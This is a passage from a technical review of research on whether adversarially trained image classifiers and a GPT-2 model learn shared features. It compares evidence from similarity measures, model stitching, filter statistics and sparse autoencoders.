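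Nanda and colleagues describe the robust network's invariances as "superior". They tested this by adding a partly robust network, trained with a one-step attack instead of the usual ten steps. Under attack, the ten-step network classified 51.5% of images correctly, the one-step network 34.6% and the standard network none. The table gives the STIR score for each pair of networks.

| Images generated from | Tested on ten-step | Tested on one-step | Tested on standard |
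|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step robust network | – | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| One-step robust network | 0.86 | – | 0.52 |
| Standard network | 0.41 | 0.34 | – |

In all three pairs, the score is higher when the images come from the more robust network. The score between two standard networks can also depend on which one supplies the images (0.605 versus 0.562 above), but the gaps here are larger, at 0.07 to 0.18. The one-step network shares most of its invariances with the ten-step network even though it is much easier to attack, so a fairly weak form of adversarial training may produce most of the agreement. On the standard network's images, however, the one-step network scored lower than the ten-step network, so the score does not fall steadily as robustness increases.

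### Across layers, architectures and datasets

The scores so far are for the last layer before classification. Nanda and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds layer by layer. In standard networks, the early layers shared many invariances and the later ones shared fewer. In adversarially trained networks, the scores were about equally high from the first layer to the last. This held for ResNet-18 and for VGG16, an older design without residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output).

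Nanda and colleagues then compared the last layers of four architectures, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG16 and VGG19, using two seeds for each. The two ResNets shared many invariances under either kind of training. Adversarial training also raised the scores between ResNets and VGG networks to a high level. CKA was uniformly high among networks trained the same way, so it would not have shown this difference. In a presentation of the results, they suggest that residual connections raise scores by preserving the features of the early layers, where networks are most similar. If so, architecture affects how closely standard networks resemble one another, and adversarial training reduces that effect.

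Changing the dataset has a larger effect. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 classes. With standard training, the final layers shared almost no invariances, presumably because those layers were specialised for each network's own classes. Adversarial training raised the scores substantially in every layer. This is stronger evidence than another comparison of seeds, because the networks learned different labels from different photographs. But the datasets share a format and much of their subject matter, and both robust networks had the same kind of objective.

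The amount of training data also affects how similar networks are. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on growing portions of CIFAR-10, adding 5,000 images at a time up to 45,000. Under both standard and adversarial training, each network shared more invariances with the one before it as the portion grew, until the scores levelled off. Some disagreement between networks trained on few images may therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than a difference in objective.

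### Evidence from other methods

STIR itself might produce the result, so a different kind of test is useful. Feather and colleagues made metamers from one vision network at a time and checked whether nearly 30 other networks could classify them. The other networks generally failed on metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 and on those from networks trained without labels, but did significantly better on metamers from adversarially trained networks.

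Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a single network. If it had added new invariances that other networks lacked, the trained network's metamers would have become harder for those networks to classify. The method resembles STIR in that both start from noise and match one network's activations, but Feather and colleagues measure correct classification, while STIR uses CKA.

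Networks can also be compared without matching their representations, by testing whether attacks transfer between them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made against robust networks transfer better than those made against standard networks, and transfer best when the target network is also robust. Its explanation is that adversarial training shifts networks towards more meaningful features, which different networks share, so an attack on those features in one network also affects the others. Because shared features would naturally lead to shared weaknesses, this result supports the modified universality hypothesis, though it is bad for security.

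Robust networks may also converge when their underlying learning task differs. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in three ways:

- ordinary supervised learning
- contrastive learning, which uses no labels
- supervised contrastive learning, which uses the labels to teach the network to represent photographs from the same class similarly

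With standard training, networks from different learning schemes had similar early layers but very dissimilar later ones. Adversarial training, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, made the later layers notably more similar. Ghofrani and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial training leads to a universal set of representations regardless of the learning scheme.

Comparing networks trained with and without labels is a good test, because shared labels can't explain any agreement between them. But Ghofrani and colleagues compared the networks using CKA on adversarial images, which weakens the evidence. Attacks change a standard network's representation a lot and a robust network's only a little, so standard networks could look dissimilar on these images even if they represent unaltered photographs in much the same way. CKA also can't separate features that occur together,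 which was the reason for using inverted images. The result makes convergence across learning schemes plausible, but a comparison using STIR would test it better.

### Networks made robust in different ways

If robustness itself leads networks to the same features, the method used to achieve it shouldn't matter much. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with two alternatives, TRADES and MART. TRADES minimises the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. MART gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies. All three methods produced ResNet-18 networks with similar accuracy on clean and attacked images.

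Most of these networks shared invariances only moderately, with STIR scores around 0.5 across their layers. Two networks trained with ordinary adversarial training had scored above 0.9, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the lower scores. Two equally robust networks were therefore no more alike than the two standard networks that differed only in their seed, though this comparison is rough because the robust networks' scores cover all layers and the standard networks' scores cover only the last.

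However, the TRADES network and the adversarially trained one agreed better than the other pairs. All the scores were much higher for VGG16, although the MART and adversarially trained networks still differed. The exact training objectives are uncertain, because the paper gives the weight on the extra term in TRADES and MART as 0.1 in one place and 1.0 in another.

Even so, this is the most serious problem for a strong reading of the modified universality hypothesis. Much of the agreement among robust networks seems to come from their shared training method and not from robustness alone. The comparisons across seeds and architectures that produced high scores couldn't detect this, because all their robust networks were trained with the same method. The hypothesis is safer as a claim about networks that share a form of adversarial training, which is a narrower claim than its wording suggests.

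### The worst case

The scores above use whichever matching images the search finds. Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that the reference network represents like the original photograph but the other network represents as differently as possible. On these images, STIR fell to between 0.06 and 0.09 for the two standard networks, between 0.08 and 0.10 for the two robust networks, and between 0.05 and 0.07 for the mixed pair.

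Even two robust networks that agree almost perfectly on average are therefore far from identical. But the worst-case score is a poor way to compare kinds of training, because every pair scores very low on it. Nanda and colleagues called it too pessimistic for that purpose and used the average score for the rest of their study.

They tried to measure how hard it was to make two networks disagree in this way. The search had to change a photograph by an average ℓ2 distance of about 8.6 for the standard pair and 16 to 17 for the robust pair. They took the larger distance as confirmation that the robust networks share more invariances. The mixed pair casts doubt on this, because the direction with the higher STIR score needed a change of only 7.4, while the direction with the lower score needed 19.3. Robust networks need larger changes to their inputs before their representations move, whether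 or not they share invariances, and this could explain the distances.

Disagreements of this kind also occur between larger networks and on images that are more than noise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each of the six possible pairs, they searched the outputs of an image generator for images that the two classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "garbage truck". The generator was trained on ImageNet, so the images contained object-like forms. They found such disagreements for every pair of classifiers and every combination of eight classes, 1,008 images in all.

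They then tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. When choosing between the two candidate labels, pairs of these networks agreed 67.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time on the same images, so the networks' low agreement doesn't simply mean the images were impossible to classify.

Reznik and colleagues chose these images to provoke disagreement, so 67.2% is a poor guide to how often robust networks disagree on ordinary photographs. The 17 networks also differed in architecture and training method, and some used extra training data. The study included no standard networks, so it can't show whether they would have agreed less. It does rule out the strictest version of universality, in which any two robust classifiers would respond the same way to every recognisable image.

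## Where agreement among robust networks fails, and what explains it

Reznik and colleagues had to search for images on which robust classifiers disagree. Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks also disagree on ordinary photographs, and more often as they become more robust. They retested the modified universality hypothesis because the original evidence came only from ImageNet, relied heavily on CKA, and compared representations instead of predicted labels.

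### Similar representations, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They trained the same seven on CIFAR-10, and four architectures on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used ℓ2 perturbation radii of 0 (standard training), 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, but stopped at 1 for CIFAR-10 because its images are much smaller. Each comparison paired two architectures trained on the same dataset at the same radius.

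They compared predictions in two ways. The agreement rate is the share of images to which both networks give the same label. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full lists of class probabilities, so it also picks up differences in confidence. For representations, they used linear CKA and three other measures:

- Procrustes similarity rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.
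- Jaccard similarity finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in both networks, then divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct images in the two lists. If five neighbours are shared, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
- Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of points, such as their clusters and loops.

On ordinary photographs, the networks' predictions agreed less on average as the radius grew. Their class probabilities didn't become more similar either, and that similarity varied more from pair to pair among the more robust networks.

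On inverted images, agreement rose with robustness on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though the networks still differed noticeably. The two trends are compatible, because inverted images from robust networks contain visible parts of the target that a second network can also use, while those from standard networks usually don't.

Klabunde and colleagues seem to have used a short search to produce these images. They describe changing each starting image in three steps, whereas Jones and colleagues allowed up to 2,000. This makes the exact scores hard to compare, although scores rise with robustness in both studies.

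More robust ImageNet networks had more similar representations on all four measures, for both ordinary photographs and inverted images, so the original finding was not just a product of CKA. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, similarity still rose with robustness on inverted images, but on ordinary photographs only the Jaccard score correlated significantly with it.

These exceptions weaken the hypothesis, but they may have other causes. On ImageNet100, similarity was already high, so it had little room to rise, and four architectures give only six pairs at each radius. On CIFAR-10, three of the seven standard networks had accuracies below 84%, while the best reached 94.2%. At a radius of 1, accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. Some of these networks may have differed because they were poorly trained.

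### Disagreement in the final layer

If two networks represent most photographs alike but a few very differently, their average similarity could be high even though their predictions differ on those few. Klabunde and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet networks trained at a radius of 3 by calculating similarity separately for images on which two networks agreed and images on which they disagreed.

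CKA, Procrustes similarity and the topological measure all gave higher similarity for the images on which the networks disagreed. Jaccard similarity was lower for those images, but by less than one of the ten neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues concluded that the representations were not different enough to explain the disagreement, and turned to the final layer, which converts a representation into a label.

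The final layer could be responsible for the disagreement. Suppose two networks have identical representations and give every image the same "wolf" score between 0 and 1, but one labels an image "wolf" above 0.4 and the other above 0.6. They disagree on every image that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Small differences in representation could have the same effect. If both networks use a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.49 in one and 0.51 in the other gets two different labels. Such a small difference would barely change an overall similarity score, so the comparison of agreeing and disagreeing images can't rule out this explanation.

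Retraining the final layer is a better test. Klabunde and colleagues removed this layer from each robust network, kept the rest fixed, and trained a new linear classifier with 30 passes through the ordinary ImageNet training set. The new classifiers were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the originals, but they agreed with one another more than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks did. This did not hold for pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

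Lower accuracy usually reduces agreement, so this is good evidence that much of the disagreement can be removed without changing the representations. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original final layers had too little time to converge. Earlier research found that layers converge roughly in order, from first to last, so the final layer may receive a stable representation only near the end of training.

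But retraining changed more than the timing. All the new classifiers used the same simple training procedure, and the loss in robustness suggests that they were no longer optimised to resist attack. Fitting a linear classifier to a fixed representation is also much easier than training a whole network, and different runs cannot end up in separate local minima. Any of these changes might have increased agreement. Retraining the final layers of standard networks in the same way would show whether the improvement depends on robust representations.

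### How much of the disagreement comes from lost accuracy?

Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, because two networks that are both right must give the same label, while two that are both wrong can give different ones. The ImageNet networks lost a lot of accuracy on unaltered photographs:

| Architecture | Standard | Radius 3 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 53.1% | 16.7 |
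| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 62.8% | 13.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 66.9% | 10.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 77.9% | 69.7% | 8.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.3% | 65.9% | 11.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.4% | 66.1% | 11.3 |
| VGG-16 | 73.7% | 56.8% | 16.9 |

The gap between the best and worst networks also grew, from about 8 to 17 points. Some networks did worse at intermediate radii than the trend would suggest (DenseNet-161 reached only 60.1% at a radius of 1), so the comparison between radii 0 and 3 is more reliable than the exact pattern between them.

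Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain that raw agreement is misleading here because it doesn't correct for accuracy. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of images and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of them. At 50% accuracy, both will be right on only 25%. They note that Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't correct for accuracy either, so both measures that Klabunde and colleagues applied to predictions have this problem.

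*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two networks with the same architecture, trained on separate samples of data, disagree at nearly the same rate as they make errors. If two copies of ResNet-50 followed this rule, the increase in errors alone would lower their agreement from about 76% with standard training to 63% with adversarial training at a radius of 3.

This rule can't be an exact correction, though, because Klabunde and colleagues compared different architectures, and Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theory behind the rule can break down as disagreement increases. Accuracy also doesn't determine agreement. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that a perfectly repeatable training procedure would produce networks that never disagree, however inaccurate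 they were.

Klabunde and colleagues took accuracy into account by calculating the highest and lowest agreement possible given the accuracies of each pair of networks. The agreement they observed was well below the maximum. They acknowledged that agreement rises with robustness when measured relative to this range, but they thought the minimum was unrealistic because it assumes that the two networks' correct answers overlap as little as possible and that the networks never make the same mistake.

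The choice of correction can change the conclusion. The table below uses the real accuracies of ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2, with invented agreement rates of 80% and 70%. The chance level assumes independent errors and ignores the small probability that both networks choose the same wrong label.

| | Standard | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible agreement | 52.8% | 29.7% |
| Agreement by chance | 58.4% | 42.0% |
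| Highest possible agreement | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Invented agreement rate | 80% | 70% |
| Position within the possible range | 59% | 61% |
| Share of the distance from chance to 100% | 52% | 48% |

A ten-point fall in agreement becomes a slight increase under the first correction and a slight decrease under the second. The fall still matters to anyone replacing one robust network with another, because more predicted labels will change. But it is weak evidence that robust networks have learned less similar features.

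### Two readings of the convergence

The abstract of *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* gives two possible explanations for the convergence of representations on ImageNet. It describes robust networks as tending toward "a universal set of representations", and robust training as "a strong prior constraint" on the functions that networks can learn.

Robust networks may agree because adversarial training uncovers features that any good learner would find (shared structure), or because it rules out so many functions that the remaining ones have to be alike, whether or not they capture anything important about the visual world (shared constraint).

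Tsipras and colleagues' task has one strong input and 10,000 weak ones. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.08, every adversarially trained linear classifier relies on the strong input alone. The classifiers agree because adversarial training rules out the weak inputs, but the strong input is also a real regularity in the data. At a radius of 0.9, the strong input becomes useless too, because the radius exceeds its 0.8 correlation with the label. No classifier's output then depends on the image. The classifiers agree perfectly but have learned nothing, so agreement alone can't establish that networks have found shared structure.

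Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Uncovering Universal Features*, lean toward shared structure as the explanation. They suggest that the features of one slightly robust network may be informative about every non-robust network trained on the same kind of data. A constraint on the robust network can't by itself explain this, because the non-robust networks were trained without it. Jones and colleagues found that a network's similarity to standard networks also rises with its robustness, which supports shared structure for the same reason.

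The constraint reading has a more formal basis in Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*. Their starting point is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more similar those solutions are likely to be. They consider two networks whose representations match up to a linear transformation in two adjacent layers, and prove that some individual neurons in the earlier layer must also match, apart from scaling. The guaranteed share is

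$$\frac{\text{smallest number of neurons the task forces the layer to use}}{\text{number of neurons in the layer}}$$

A neuron counts as used if its nonlinear response affects the next layer on the images in the task. If the task needs at least 60 of the layer's 100 neurons to be used, at least 60% must match. A harder task may need more neurons and so guarantee a closer match.

Adversarial training is plausibly a harder task, because the network must correctly label every image within the radius instead of just one. But the theorem's guarantee is strongest for networks that solve their task well and have few spare neurons. The robust ResNet-50 misclassifies more than a third of unaltered photographs, and training on the same task can't make two networks agree on images that neither has learned to classify.

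The constraint reading also has some difficulty explaining Klabunde and colleagues' results. The adversarial objective applies directly to a network's outputs and only indirectly to its representations, so if it left very few possible functions, we would expect predictions to converge at least as clearly as representations. The loss of accuracy weakens this objection, but the constraint evidently allows many different classifiers.

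A third possibility is that the agreement comes from the training algorithm. The Platonic representation hypothesis proposes that large models converge on similar representations even when their data and objectives differ. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies a simplified model in which most solutions that minimise the loss do not share representations. Networks converge anyway because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, favours solutions that do. Robust and standard training normally use the same algorithm, so comparing the resulting networks can't test this explanation.

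### What would separate the readings

The two readings make different predictions about networks trained under different robustness requirements:

| What varies | Shared structure predicts | Shared constraint predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | Similarity levels off once the fragile features are gone, and networks trained at different radii keep a common core | Similarity keeps rising with the radius and is highest between networks trained at similar radii |
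| Training method | Any method that achieves the same robustness leads to the same features | Similarity depends on how closely the objectives match |
| Norm | Networks trained with different norms learn largely the same features | Each norm leaves a different set of features |

The results on radius slightly favour the constraint reading. Klabunde and colleagues found that the rise in CKA on ImageNet showed no sign of levelling off at a radius of 3. They compared networks only at matching radii, but *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) compares them across radii, using a version of CKA that is sensitive to small-scale differences. A network trained at a radius of 5 was more similar to one trained at 3 than to one trained at 0.1. However, a network trained at 0.1 is almost a standard network and probably keeps many fragile features, so the shared-structure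 reading predicts the same result. A more informative test would compare the similarity between networks trained at 1 and 5 with the similarity between two networks trained at 5.

The evidence on training methods is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' finding that equally robust networks trained with different methods shared only moderate invariances favours a constraint that depends on the exact objective. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, found much smaller differences between methods. They trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with standard training, ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART, then did the following:

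1. Measure how strongly small, smooth distortions of an image change each network's representation.
2. Average these sensitivities over many images from a class.
3. Find the distortions for which the average sensitivity differs most between two groups of networks.
4. Apply those distortions to new images and test whether they still separate new networks from the two groups.

The distortions separated standard networks from the three robust groups with scores of 0.99, 1.22 and 1.14. The score separating adversarial training from TRADES was only 0.28. TRADES and MART differed slightly but reliably, and adversarial training and MART hardly differed.

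The two studies may disagree because they examined different images. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used small distortions of photographs, while Nanda and colleagues' images began as random noise and could end up far from any photograph. All three robust methods train networks to be stable near photographs, so the networks would agree there but could differ elsewhere. But the studies also rank the methods differently. TRADES was closest to ordinary adversarial training in Nanda and colleagues' results, while MART was closest in Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's. The ranking may depend on training details, such as how much weight each method gives to its extra terms.

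Changing the norm could be the most revealing comparison, because it can reverse which features are robust. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.08 defeats the average of the weak inputs but not the strong input. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 1.5 can move the strong input from 1 to −0.5, reversing its sign. If the attacker instead spreads the perturbation evenly over the 10,000 weak inputs, each moves by only 0.015. Their average then has a mean of 0.025 on the correct side, and its sign still matches the label 99.4% of the time.

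This may not hold for photographs, since a large, clear outline might survive both kinds of attack. Klabunde and colleagues used only ℓ2 attacks, so their results can't show whether networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks would also learn the features their robust networks share.

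## What standard and robust networks have in common

To test whether networks still learn a feature when the training objective changes, researchers have to look for it in both a standard network and a robust one, ideally with the same architecture and trained on the same photographs and labels. Comparing robust networks only with each other can't test this, because they all share the adversarial objective.

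The robust network may have dropped the feature, kept using it, or kept it without using it, as may happen with the wheel detectors Wei and colleagues discuss. An unused feature still counts as recurring, although a study of the network's labels alone would miss it.

A robust network trained from random weights did not start with the standard network's features, so it "keeps" or "drops" them only figuratively. Some researchers instead begin adversarial training from a finished standard network. That test is easier to pass, since a feature can survive simply because the extra training didn't change it.

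### A feature that only robust networks share

*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the 3×3 filters of 71 public robust networks, spanning 13 architectures, with those of standard networks of the same architectures. Both sets of filters were combinations of nearly the same basic patterns, but in different proportions. The filters differed most in the first layer and the deepest layers.

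In the first layer, the standard networks had a varied set of filters. Almost all the robust networks had many filters that add up a single pixel's colour channels and ignore its neighbours. Gavrikov and Keuper think these filters act as thresholds that remove small perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues had found an extreme case in two robust networks for handwritten digits, which differed only in their random starting weights. Both used just 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer, and each of those filters had a single non-zero weight. Its output for a pixel of brightness *x* is

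$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *α* and *β* are constants. Suppose *α* is 1, *β* is 0.5 and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.3. A black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.3 at most, so the output stays at zero and the attack on that pixel has no effect.

Thresholding filters recur across seeds and architectures in robust networks, so they would count as universal in a study of robust networks alone. Comparison with standard networks suggests that the adversarial objective produces them, although some of the robust networks also had extra training data.

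Filter statistics can't show what happened to most other features, because two networks could have the same mixture of filter shapes but connect them into different detectors. The gap between robust and standard filters shrank on harder datasets. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, it was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the ImageNet networks had fewer of these filters and were less robust, which may explain the small gap.

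### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, applied it to standard and robust networks as follows:

1. Cut both networks after the same layer. Keep the first part of one network (the front) and the last part of the other (the end).
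2. Insert a small layer between them that converts the front's activations into a form the end can use. It may only take weighted sums of the activations at each image position and add constants.
3. Train the inserted layer and leave everything else fixed.
4. Measure the accuracy of the joined network.

If *f* is the front network, *g* the end network and *T* the inserted layer, the joined network computes

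$$g_{>l}\big(T(f_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

where *l* is the layer at which they meet. The inserted layer is too simple to learn the task by itself, so high accuracy means that the front already provides the information that the end needs.

Balogh and Jelasity used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and joined them after each of their eight blocks of layers. When they trained the inserted layer on ordinary photographs, every combination worked, and joining a standard and a robust network at any block gave an accuracy between those of the two originals. So the two kinds of network carry compatible information about the classes of unaltered photographs at every depth.

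However, a joined network with a standard front and a robust end lost all its robustness unless the join came within the first few blocks. A network with a robust front and a standard end stayed robust only if the join was near the output.

Training the inserted layer can destroy robustness even when the joined networks have identical features, so a loss of robustness does not by itself show that standard networks lack the features that make robust networks robust. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by joining each robust network to itself. The inserted layer only had to pass the activations on unchanged, but training it on ordinary photographs raised accuracy at almost every block and reduced robustness, much as when they joined two different robust networks.

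They solved this by training the inserted layer adversarially. The table summarises the results when half of its training images were attacked.

| Front | End | Joined near the input | Joined near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Accurate and robust | Accurate and robust |
| Standard | Robust | Accurate, with some robustness | Accurate but not robust |
| Robust | Standard | Less accurate, no meaningful robustness | Accurate and robust |
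| Standard | Standard | Less accurate, no meaningful robustness | Accurate, almost no robustness |

When only attacked images were used, the inserted layer sometimes assigned most images to a single class, which is correct one time in ten regardless of the attack.

The second row is the most informative about standard features. The first few blocks of a standard network provide some features that a robust network can use under attack, but from the middle onwards the inserted layer could not extract any. This is surprising because the STIR scores showed that standard networks respond to some of the changes that matter to robust ones. Entangled features, which Springer and colleagues proposed, could explain both results. If a standard network builds its outline detector partly from fragile patterns, the detector will respond correctly to unaltered photographs but fail under attack. The two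 networks would then appear to share that detector only in comparisons that exclude attacked images.

The networks also differed in more than their training objective. The two robust ones came from a public collection, and their developers had trained them with more elaborate methods than ordinary adversarial training.

### Why the last layers match

A standard network's last blocks can replace a robust network's without much loss of accuracy or robustness. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the labels. By the last layers, both kinds of network have clustered images by class. The layer inserted to join the two networks then only has to line up one network's ten clusters with the other's, whichever features produced them.

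They tested this idea by joining networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, to one trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Both datasets have ten classes. The last blocks were still interchangeable, provided that the inserted layer was trained on the front network's dataset. The last blocks of a digit classifier can recognise cats this way, so being able to swap blocks near the output is poor evidence that two networks share features.

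The standard blocks also passed on more visual detail than one might expect. Balogh and Jelasity joined the first six blocks of a robust network to the last blocks of a standard one and applied image inversion to the combined network. The resulting images were recognisable, perhaps more so than those from the complete robust network. They conclude that standard and robust networks differ most in the middle, where the representation is past simple patterns but has not yet separated the classes.

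### Similarity layer by layer

Standard and robust networks look much less similar when compared using CKA. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared every layer of a standard network with every layer of a robust one and found very low similarity. The comparison used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on two small subsets of ImageNet, with the rest of the set-up kept the same for both kinds of training.

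In standard networks, neighbouring layers also formed blocks with similar representations, and layers in different blocks were less alike. These blocks faded as the perturbation radius grew, and in robust networks even distant layers had similar representations. Cianfarani and colleagues take this to mean that the layers of robust networks are less specialised.

Two networks can be stitched together successfully even when their CKA is low. Suppose each network has one neuron that separates cats from dogs and another that separates indoor from outdoor scenes. In the first network the animal signal is ten times as strong as the scene signal, and in the second the scene signal is ten times as strong as the animal signal. If the two properties are uncorrelated, linear CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, although the networks have the same features. An inserted layer could rescale the signals and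 join the networks perfectly. A low CKA score may therefore reflect a change in how strongly a network represents its features, or the loss of some of them.

Early layers may have more in common. Cianfarani and colleagues found that attacks hardly changed the representations in the early layers of standard networks, in some cases up to a third of the way through the network. This fits the stitching result that the first few blocks provide some robust features. They also found that early layers settled within the first few passes through the training data under both kinds of training, and inferred that these layers play similar roles. That inference is weaker, because two networks can settle equally quickly on different features.

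In the same study, networks trained to resist attacks under different norms had similar representations, as far as CKA can measure similarity. This suggests that a common set of robust features survives whichever norm is used.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Comparing whole layers can't show which features a network kept. Individual neurons are often a poor guide too, because features in superposition overlap, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

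A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to separate them. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and reconstructs each pattern of activations by adding together just a few of those directions. Researchers treat each direction as a possible feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) predicted that making a network robust would require it to give up superposition and represent fewer features. When features overlap, an attacker can disturb one of them by slightly activating many others.

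Gorton and Lewis tested this on real networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ImageNet ResNet-18s trained with ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active directions. With the same number of active directions, reconstructions were consistently more accurate for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other change that would have the same effect.

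Another possible explanation is that most of the variation in a robust network's activations lies along a few strong directions. A sparse autoencoder would then reconstruct the activations more easily, whether or not the weaker features had disappeared.

### Fewer features or more?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They first calculated each dictionary feature's share *p* of the total activation, then combined the shares into an "effective" number of features:

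$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give *F* = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6.

In small networks, adversarial training as much as doubled this number with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle and increased up to fourfold in the deep layers. The increase disappeared when Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide. They propose that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it has little.

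This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, who also studied ResNet-18s but used networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, which is much harder than CIFAR-10. However, the measures also differ. The effective number rises if a network uses the same features more evenly. In the example above, it could go from 2.6 to 4 without any new features.

In Elimadi's small networks with artificial features, adversarial training dropped exactly the weak ones. In a separate experiment where all 100 features were equally strong, it still dropped more of them than standard training did. Elimadi reports that the dropped features tended to interfere more with others.

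Even in these small networks, the reduction depends on how rare the features are. Elimadi studied data in which each feature was absent 78% to 90% of the time, and left out data with rarer features because both standard and robust training kept every feature there. The networks also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" meant only that a feature was weak. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to a fragile pattern that is useful for classification.

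### Two versions of GPT-2

In September 2026, Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* extended the comparison to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi took two copies of the trained model and trained each on the same additional billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one with standard training and the other with adversarial training.

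Changing a letter or word would visibly alter the text, so the attacker perturbed the vector that represents each token inside the model. For the main robust model, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was limited to 10% of the average norm of these vectors. An attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

The main test was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time. Elimadi trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and counted the features that were active at the important words. The robust model had 26% fewer than the standard one (1,196 versus 1,612).

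Most of these active features had little influence on the answer. By an approximate measure of each feature's effect, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total in the robust model, and 343 did in the standard one. In both models, these were fewer than a quarter of the active features.

Elimadi also looked for the circuit behind the behaviour. The model has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. The method keeps the most important edges and gives the others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that this reduced circuit recovers. The table shows the smallest circuit tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

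| Faithfulness | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed fewer edges only at the highest levels. The same advantage appeared at other attack strengths and with a different text dataset. The ratios are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes. For instance, the standard model might have reached 90% with fewer than 4,000 edges.

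The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model's activations, as Gorton and Lewis would predict. The variation in those activations was also more concentrated in a few directions, which Elimadi treats as independent confirmation that the representation is simpler. But both results would also be expected if this concentration, rather than a loss of features, made the activations easier to reconstruct.

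These counts don't measure whether the two models share features. The robust model's 1,196 features could all be among the standard model's 1,612, or the two sets could overlap very little. Each autoencoder has its own dictionary, and the entries in one are not matched to entries in the other. Bereska and colleagues warn that even two autoencoders trained on the same network can give different counts, although Elimadi found fewer active features in the robust model with all three seeds tried. Both models started from the same trained model, so any features they share may be inherited from it.

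### Matching features one by one

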